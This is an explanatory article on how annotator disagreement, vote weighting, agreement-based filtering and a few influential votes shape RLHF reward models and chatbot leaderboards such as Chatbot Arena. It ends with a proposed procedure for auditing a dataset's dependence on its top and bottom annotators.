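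With equal votes, the brief answer gets 74 percent of the labels on a contested comparison. With the weights, it gets 90 percent of the total. Since 80 percent of people prefer brief answers, equal votes understate the majority by 6 percentage points, while weighting overstates it by 10. In a reward model, weighting would widen the gap between the two answers' scores from about 1.0 to 2.2 points.

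The developer can avoid this mistake by measuring accuracy only on comparisons with a clear answer, where both groups score 0.9. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) recommend unambiguous test questions for this reason in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, though they did not evaluate them. But a developer who thinks brevity is obviously better will write test questions that everyone who likes detail will fail.

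### How much disagreement is error

In real preference data, a large share of comparisons divide annotators. *Diverging Preferences* counts a comparison as divided if annotators chose different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39 percent of comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by likely cause, and a disagreement could have several:

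| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row clearly describes cases where a more careful or knowledgeable annotator would have chosen better. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from people's differing preferences, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers and didn't ask the annotators. If an annotator chooses at random between a long answer and a short one, any resulting disagreement looks just like one about length. The table therefore probably overstates how much disagreement is due to taste.

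Collecting more ordinary labels would not settle the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the overall split. A 50–50 split could come from two camps with firm opposite views, from people who all waver, or from people who have no preference but must pick an answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in a dataset of hateful posts with three annotators each, where a 2–1 split may only mean that one person misread the post.

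Repeated questions can separate the first two cases. For each annotator, let m be the probability of choosing answer A minus the probability of choosing B. Saravanan and colleagues show that

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = ½ × (variance of m between people).

On the contested comparisons in the example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 38.5 percent of the time, while one annotator contradicts themselves 18 percent of the time. The 20.5-point gap reflects the two camps. If there were no camps and everyone chose the brief answer with a probability of 74 percent, both rates would be 38.5 percent. To find people who have no preference, the developer needs to let annotators say that they have none.

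Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, with 512 ordinary labels for each comparison. Real preference datasets usually have one to five labels per comparison, so a developer would have to average the gap over many comparisons. As in other repeat tests, the developer can also mistake annotators' remembered choices and fixed habits for real differences in taste.

Some developers use a definition to separate errors from differences in taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats the remaining disagreement as real. But it counts a disagreement as "valid" only when annotators agree on which answer is better and differ over how good or bad the other one is, so the definition excludes readers who prefer the other answer.

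### Judging people within their own group

Another remedy is to compare annotators with people who share their background. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of annotators in three datasets of Wikipedia comments, each with about ten labels per comment. Of the comments that both groups had rated, native English speakers called 16.9 percent toxic and non-native speakers 11.8 percent. Women called 16.4 percent toxic and men 12.1 percent.

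They then calculated each annotator's error rates, using the majority vote as the truth. Age had a statistically significant effect on these rates in all three datasets, language and gender in some, and education in none. But like the weights in the 80–20 example, these rates count every departure from the majority as an error, so they show that groups use different standards but not which group is more accurate.

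The GroupAnno method uses an annotator's groups as a first guess at that person's error rates, which helps when someone has given few labels. In simulations with 40 annotators, it recovered about 92.5 percent of the true labels, compared with about 91 percent for the best method that ignored groups. On the real Wikipedia data, it improved the trained model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GroupAnno assumes one true label for everyone, so it corrects for a group's different standard instead of preserving it.

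*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each group its own true answer and counts only departures from that answer as errors. In the 80–20 example, this would give both groups an accuracy of 0.9 and the same weight. The paper's main simulation is very similar to that example. It splits 150 annotators 80–20 into two groups, who label 500 items with five labels each, and up to a quarter of the labels are random.

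As the share of contested items rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's procedure and MACE became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

However, recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92 percent of the minority's answers when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, but more than 15 were needed when it made up only 10 percent. With five randomly assigned labels and a 10 percent minority, 59 percent of items have no label from the minority. Assigning some minority annotators to every item would be cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

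Ivey and colleagues also tested NUTMEG on real ratings, grouping annotators by age, gender, race or education. For politeness, models trained on its labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw data. For offensiveness, the choice of training data made no significant difference, perhaps because people's views on it didn't vary with these traits. A preference for brief answers may not vary with them either.

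### Keeping each person's labels

A developer who keeps a record of who gave each label doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) illustrate what happens without such a record in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, pooled their choices and trained a model on them. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. In a similar experiment, they simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. A language model trained on the pooled choices wrote many medium-length sentences. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

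*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses individual annotators' labels to let developers choose explicitly whose judgments count. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. A model trained on these ratings predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury of 12, for example with six women, and the software repeatedly draws matching annotators and combines their predicted ratings.

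A standard model that made one prediction for everybody missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about annotators' groups, such as race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from differences between individuals that their groups didn't explain. The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white ones. Modelling individuals reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

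The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed 16 of them. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on 13.6 percent of comments, mostly ones on which annotators were divided. Some of these differences may come from using a different kind of model rather than from the choice of jurors, and the experiment doesn't show that the juries' verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and recommend that developers publish the composition of their juries.

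Individual labels can also help a reward model identify where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree. One trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict a spread of scores as well as an average. On MultiPref, it was as accurate as an ordinary one. Given a strongly divided comparison and one that wasn't, it identified the divided one 61.5 percent of the time, which is better than the ordinary model's 45.8 percent but not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

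A simpler option is to train on the share of annotators who chose each answer, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does with four preference datasets. If three of four people prefer answer A, the target for A is 75 percent. This preserves how divided the annotators were but not who chose which answer.

### Rewarding conformity

Selecting annotators by agreement can exclude a minority before annotation begins. Suppose applicants from the 80–20 pool take a test with 20 comparisons, half of them contested, and must agree with an expert from the majority on at least 15 to pass. About 99 percent of majority applicants would pass, but fewer than one in 500 minority applicants would. Agreement between two annotators on contested comparisons would then rise from 62 to 82 percent, although nobody had become more careful. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning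 from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes a real case in which researchers tried to reduce disagreement by forming a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether filters based on agreement remove spammers or dissenters. They found only two suitable public datasets that still included responses from people the original researchers had identified as spammers. One has safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other is an opinion survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers.

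On the survey, none of the filters classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at every setting at least half of the people they removed were genuine. On the safety ratings, MACE and a filter based on Cohen's kappa helped when they removed only the worst few percent, but beyond about 5 percent, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators. A developer who keeps only the top tenth of annotators removes 90 percent, which is far outside the range where these filters worked.

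The filters also relied on a wrong assumption about how spammers behave. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. An annotator who always gives the most common answer agrees with others quite often, so a filter based on agreement may rate them above a careful annotator who disagrees.

Annotators who rely on the same chatbot, as some contractors reportedly do, benefit in the same way. Suppose 100 annotators are all right 75 percent of the time, but 20 of them copy one chatbot. Each copier agrees with a random colleague about 70 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for everyone else, so an agreement-based method would give the copiers extra weight. Comparing workers only on items to which the chatbot gave the same label, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues did, could expose them. Replacing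 gold questions regularly should make them harder to recognise, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from answering them.

### Habits and lapses

Giving a group of annotators more weight also gives more weight to tastes that have nothing to do with their accuracy. In the earlier pool of 100, ten annotators have an accuracy of 0.95 and 90 have 0.60. Suppose the ten all like bulleted lists and the others are evenly divided. Bulleted answers then get 55 percent of the vote with equal weights and 72 percent with log-odds weights.

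Lodoen and Orchard argue that annotators' ideas of good English look like neutral rules to users because users cannot see who made the choices. They offer no measurements, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in which the annotators' demographic make-up changed the trained model's behaviour. Geva and colleagues found a related problem in test questions, which carried the habits of the people who wrote them.

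Capping the weights limits this effect. If the ten can have at most twice the weight of the others, bulleted answers get 59 percent. The cap still keeps most of the benefit for questions with right answers. By the near-chance approximation, capped weights need about 17 percent more labels than ideal weights, while equal votes need 60 percent more.

A cap also limits the damage when a trusted person gets tired or acts in bad faith. Suppose Ana, with an accuracy of 0.95, votes with four people who have an accuracy of 0.60. Her log-odds weight is larger than those of the other four combined, so she decides every comparison. If her accuracy then drops to 0.60 and nobody updates her weight, the result is worse than an equal vote:

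| Voting rule | Right answers when Ana is at 0.95 | Right answers when Ana drops to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Full log-odds weights | 95% | 60% |
| Ana counts twice | 87% | 66% |
| Equal votes | 80% | 68% |

Capped weights did poorly in the only study here that tested them directly. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated annotators whose weights rose with their agreement with the consensus, up to a limit. This weighting barely improved on a majority vote, while Dawid and Skene's procedure did clearly better. The two methods also estimate reliability differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the cap. The task was sorting products, where each item has a right answer and a shared taste does no harm.

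For annotators whose standards change over time, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A drop as large as Ana's is easy to detect. If the developer gives her 20 new gold questions and requires at least 17 right answers to pass, the result will be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, whether her accuracy is still 0.95 or has fallen to 0.60. Detecting a smaller decline takes many more questions.

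Rotating annotators would limit how much any one person's habits or lapses affect the data, but it would spread the same budget over more people, so the developer would learn less about each of them. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of predicting individual people's labels on seven datasets. The number of labels per person mattered most, more than the number of people or items. None of these studies tested rotation itself.

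### Equal weights also favour someone

The usual alternative, weighting every label equally, gives the most influence to whoever labels most. Anthropic's 20 prolific workers therefore had most of the influence over its early data, although no one had established that they were the most accurate or most representative. A developer who sets weights deliberately can at least explain and change them.

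Giving each person equal weight instead can make the result less precise. If 20 people supply 80 percent of the labels and another 80 people supply the rest, equal weight per person makes each label from the second group count 16 times as much as one from the first. Random errors in the second group's labels then have so much influence that the result is only as precise as one from about 31 percent as many equally weighted labels.

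Equal votes don't protect the minority in the 80–20 example either. Whether the brief answer has 74 or 90 percent of the vote, it wins, and a model trained to maximise the reward will mostly write brief answers. Careless labels can also hide a minority's view, and removing them can make that view easier to see. In the politeness experiment by Ivey and colleagues, even simple majority voting generally worked better than training on all the raw labels.

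Some weighting methods favor the majority less strongly. The weighting in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* makes the model learn less from either side when reliable annotators are split. But if the method has already rated the minority as unreliable, it will underestimate the controversy.

The right weights also depend on why the developer asked people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide what the model should do. If a minority of annotators has very different preferences, the developer probably has no reason to adjust for group membership under the first role, but may have one under the other two. A few people who follow a style guide closely may be enough if the developer only wants it applied, but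 a developer who wants to know what the public prefers also needs the annotators who disagree.

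## How to audit a dataset or leaderboard for dependence on a few annotators

Before reweighting annotators, a developer should find out how much the result already depends on a few of them. The direct test is to remove their labels and see how the result changes. Researchers have mostly run such tests on leaderboards, because recomputing a ranking takes much less compute than retraining a model. These audits measure dependence on individual votes rather than on the people who cast them.

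### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Nobody can try every set. According to MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000. The researchers therefore used a shortcut:

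1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leading model and a close rival, and estimate how much the gap between their scores would shrink without each vote.
3. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects.
4. Fit the model again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step rules out false alarms, although the method can still miss a set of votes that would change the ranking. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

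In a public Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed the top ten. The researchers ran the same test on other leaderboards and on sports results:

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
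| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Nobody (game results) | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena | Site visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Site visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | An AI model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | 58 experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-bench consists of 80 carefully designed questions, and its expert judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made its ranking more stable. But the ranking was also fairly stable with an AI judge, so the experts can't be the whole explanation.

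The number of models matters too. MT-bench compares six models, so if all pairs were equally common, 60 percent of its votes would involve at least one of the top two. The Chatbot Arena data has 64 models, so about 6 percent would. This difference alone could make the percentages differ by a factor of ten, though the actual factor is nearly 800.

### Influential votes need not be careful ones

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to make a Python package, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it clearly favoured the ones the users had rejected. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News that the users may have clicked the wrong answer, not paid attention, or not known which was better.

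The method tends to find votes with surprising results because these move the scores most, as they do in a reward model. The most influential votes may therefore be among the least careful.

A near-tie for first place makes a ranking sensitive to a few votes, even if every voter is careful. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,001 times. Removing three of its wins puts the other model ahead. The basketball results show the same sensitivity, and they involve no annotators. When Huang and colleagues excluded the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. Excluding the next three models as well raised this to 63.

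Random removals had much less effect. When the researchers removed a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, the leader never changed. Votes in the worst-case test are selected for their effect on the result, so the test will find a few decisive votes in any close ranking. Someone auditing annotators has to select them by some other criterion, such as their accuracy.

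### Careless and hostile voters

Changing a ranking requires removing more votes when it is based on more votes and has a clearer leader. In November 2026, the top model on Arena's text leaderboard led by seven points. If a model has 10,000 wins and 10,000 losses against evenly matched rivals, removing 400 of its wins lowers its score by about seven points.

Most visitors to LMArena cast few votes. LMArena reports that in its early months, the site received about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, or fewer than three per address. But some people vote much more. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers about 140,000 conversations from 2025, found one session with 118 votes.

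Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voters could affect the ranking by replacing 10 percent of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and one did not move. The direction seems to have been a matter of chance, because the model that rose had fallen two places when only 5 percent of the votes were random. All three models were in the middle of the ranking, and together they appeared in less than 10 percent of the comparisons. The leading models had more votes each, so they might have moved less.

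Hostile votes all push in the same direction. Each of the three models rose at least four places when 10 percent of votes went to it regardless of quality. An attacker would have to recognise the model's answers, because the site hides its name. Using the model's internal probabilities, which its developer would have, the researchers identified at least 91 percent of its answers, but wrongly attributed 10 to 13 percent of other models' answers to it. They also used a program to vote on the live site despite its bot detection, choosing only "tie" to avoid favouring any model. One person with a program could therefore supply a large share of the votes without anyone noticing.

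On such a site, low agreement is not a reliable sign of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time, and their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, because people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are better. But this requires many votes per user, and most visitors cast only a few.

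### How Arena responded

Arena already had some protection against prolific voters. LMArena (2025) listed a daily limit on votes per IP address among its safeguards and said that it was planning statistical checks and optional user accounts. The company then made several changes:

- In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for frequently repeated prompts, which now removes about 10 percent of votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).
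- In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily.
- In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently to all votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that this changed the rankings only minimally.

The January update had only a small effect, which suggests that the ranking didn't depend much on the votes the update affected. But the update combined several changes, and the changelog doesn't include the number of users the filters exclude. The filters also target the worst voters, so their effect doesn't show whether the ranking depends on the best ones.

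### An audit for training data

*Spot The Bot* (2020) is an early example of testing rankings by removing annotators instead of individual votes. In this method for ranking chatbots, annotators say whether each speaker in a conversation is a person or a bot, so the researchers can calculate how often each annotator is right. Each of the three sets of conversations had between 32 and 40 annotators, and their average accuracy ranged from 63 to 77 percent across the sets. The rankings remained stable when everyone below 75 percent was removed. This suggests that the rankings did not depend on the less accurate annotators, but testing whether they depended on the more accurate ones would require removing those instead.

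A developer could test both in a preference dataset as follows:

1. Set aside some annotators, chosen at random, to supply only test labels.
2. Count the remaining annotators' labels to measure concentration.
3. Divide these labels into two halves at random, keeping all comparisons from the same prompt together.
4. Rank the annotators on the first half by a criterion chosen in advance, such as accuracy on gold questions.
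5. Remove the top tenth's labels from the second half and train a reward model on the rest.
6. Train other reward models on the second half after removing the same number of labels at random, with the same mix of prompts. Repeat this many times.
7. Test all the reward models on the labels from the people set aside in step 1.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for the bottom tenth.

Suppose a company sets aside 40 of its 240 annotators to label 100 test comparisons each. The other 200 supply 40,000 labels, with the 20 most prolific people producing 45 percent of them. The labels are concentrated, but these 20 people may not be the most accurate.

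Each half contains 20,000 labels. The 20 people with the best accuracy in the first half supply 3,000 labels in the second, and so do the 20 with the worst, on a similar mix of prompts. A reward model trained on the whole second half is right on 70.0 percent of the test comparisons. After 99 random removals of 3,000 labels, the average is 69.5 percent, and the results range from 69.0 to 70.0. The company might then see one of these outcomes:

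| Accuracy without the top tenth | Accuracy without the bottom tenth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 67.7% | 69.4% | The quality depends on the best annotators |
| 69.4% | 71.0% | Careless annotators lower the quality, and the best are replaceable |
| 69.6% | 69.3% | The annotators are similar, or the ranking failed to tell them apart |
| 70.9% | 68.2% | The ranking put the wrong people at the top |

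In the first row, removing the top tenth lowers accuracy by 1.8 points more than removing random labels does. All 99 random removals gave higher accuracy, which would happen by chance in only about one audit in 100. The true loss may be larger, because mistakes in the test labels hide part of it. If the test annotators are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the reward model's, a measured loss of 1.8 points corresponds to a true loss of 3 points.

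In the second row, the company should remove or retrain its worst annotators but has no reason to give the best ones extra weight. If the result were 67.7 percent without the top tenth and 71.0 percent without the bottom tenth, the company would have both problems.

The third row is harder to interpret because a few gold questions don't measure an annotator's accuracy reliably. Suppose 20 of the 200 annotators have an accuracy of 0.95 and the rest have 0.75. The top-scoring tenth would include about 15 of the 20 best annotators if everyone answered 20 gold questions, but only about five if everyone answered five. In the second case, the audit could miss a real dependence.

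The fourth row could arise if the company ranked people by how much they agreed with one another, and a group with a shared bias ranked highest.

The test set also has to be large enough. If two reward models give different answers on 10 percent of the test comparisons, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.5 points with 4,000 comparisons. With 500 comparisons it is 1.4 points, so a 1.8-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

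### Choosing the right comparison

Removing 20 people also removes their particular tastes, which removing single labels at random leaves mostly intact. The company should also remove random groups of annotators who together supplied about 3,000 labels. If this lowers accuracy to 67.7 percent too, the dataset depends on having many different people rather than on the most accurate ones in particular.

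Matching the mix of prompts can hide another kind of dependence. In the example where only Ana and Ben read Portuguese, every Portuguese label is theirs. A random removal with the same mix of prompts would have to remove the same labels, so the audit would find no difference. A second set of random removals, without matching, would show how much the model loses when nobody covers those prompts. The company can then tell how much of the loss is due to which prompts Ana and Ben labelled and how much to how well they labelled them.

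### Traps

If an audit ranks annotators on the same labels it then removes, luck alone can make the dataset seem to depend on a few of them. Suppose 200 annotators each label 20 comparisons, all with an accuracy of 0.75. The luckiest tenth will get about 18 right, so removing their labels takes out data that is about 90 percent correct. The reward model gets worse, even though nobody was more careful than anyone else, and the same people would be right about 75 percent of the time on new comparisons. The audit therefore ranks annotators on one half of the data and removes their labels from the other half.

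Test labels from the top tenth would also bias the result. A reward model usually predicts the choices of the annotators who labeled its training data better than other people's, by 2.8 points in the InstructGPT experiment. That gap is larger than the loss in the first row of the table. Removing the top tenth from the training data would therefore make the model look worse on their labels, even if they differed from everyone else only in taste.

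Some annotators may look more accurate because they received easier comparisons. Suppose every annotator is right on 95 percent of easy comparisons and 55 percent of hard ones. An annotator who gets 80 percent easy comparisons will score 87 percent, while an equally careful one who gets 80 percent hard comparisons will score 63 percent. Assigning comparisons at random prevents this. If the developer didn't assign them at random, it can rank annotators using only the comparisons they all labelled, or compare each annotator's accuracy with that of others on the same comparisons.

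### Influence functions

The audit in the example requires over 100 training runs. Influence functions, which Huang and colleagues used for leaderboards, can replace most of them with an estimate based on a single run. Give each label n a weight w_n, which is 1 if the label counts and 0 if it doesn't. Let Q be the result of interest, such as the gap between two models' scores or a reward model's error on the test labels. The influence of label n is the rate at which Q changes as w_n changes slightly from 1. The estimated effect of removing a set of labels S is then:

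Q without S − Q with all labels ≈ −(sum of the influences of the labels in S)

The developer can audit annotators by adding up the influences of each person's labels. The same calculation works for the top tenth, the bottom tenth and any number of random groups, so comparing them takes little extra work.

The estimate assumes that removing labels is like reducing their weights slightly. This works well for two votes out of 57,477, but less well for 3,000 labels out of 20,000. It can also miss labels that matter only as a group, a problem called masking. If three annotators know the same specialised subject, removing any one of them may change little because the other two make up for the loss, but removing all three would do serious damage. Removing the most influential labels in steps, and recalculating after each step, reduces this problem but takes longer.

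Reward models are harder to analyse than leaderboards. A leaderboard has one score per model, so the exact ranking can be recalculated quickly after votes are removed. In all nine of Huang and colleagues' datasets, recalculating confirmed that removing the votes their method had selected changed the leader. A reward model can have billions of parameters, and training it again may give a different result, so estimates of a removal's effect are rougher. Influence functions are therefore best for deciding which removals to test, and the developer should confirm the important ones by retraining.

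### What to record and release

An audit needs more than the prompt, the answers and the choice. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets available for analysis often include timestamps, but don't reliably identify the annotators and often lack records of how tasks were assigned. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the study that examined inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, also recommend repeating items in different sessions, rewording some of them and randomising the order. A dataset designed for audits would include:

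| Information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous code for each annotator | Counting, ranking and removing their labels |
| Some comparisons labelled by several people | Estimating accuracy and allowing for difficulty |
| Some comparisons repeated in later sessions | Measuring self-consistency |
| Time taken and order of the answers | Finding rushed work and position habits |
| How the developer assigned comparisons | Checking who received easier ones |
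| Which annotators the developer excluded, and why | Knowing whether screening already removed the careless ones |

Annotator codes reduce privacy because they link everything one person wrote. A prompt about a rare illness may not identify its author, but it might when combined with the same person's prompts about their job and home town. Arena already advises users to leave sensitive information out of their prompts, but many may not do so.

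A leaderboard can largely avoid this conflict. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the names of the two models and the vote, not the text. LMArena promised to share this information for all leaderboard votes from July 2025, and Arena has since released the software that computes the ranking. If the company added a random code for each user to the vote data, outsiders could test whether the ranking depends on a few people without seeing anyone's prompts. It would also have to prevent anyone from matching these records to the conversations it publishes separately.

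Training data is harder because training a reward model requires the text. A developer who cannot publish linked prompts can still run the audit internally and publish the results.

Few public datasets currently allow the full audit. LMArena's 2025 release identifies sessions but not users, so outsiders cannot link a person's separate visits. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt, which leaves little overlap for judging accuracy. LMArena's 2023 *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* contains about 33,000 votes from over 13,000 users, according to LMSYS (2023), which then ran the site. That is about 2.5 votes per user, far too few to rank most of them.

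HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. PRISM does, but its annotators wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same answers. In PluriHarms, everyone rated the same prompts, so it's easy to rank the annotators and recompute the average ratings without some of them. But its 150 prompts are too few to train a useful reward model.

MultiPref is the best candidate for this audit because it identifies its 227 annotators and several people labelled each comparison. If a researcher set aside 27 annotators for testing, the top tenth of the rest would be 20 people. But MultiPref has only 10,461 comparisons, so each half would contain about 5,000, and the audit could detect only a fairly strong dependence on those 20 people.
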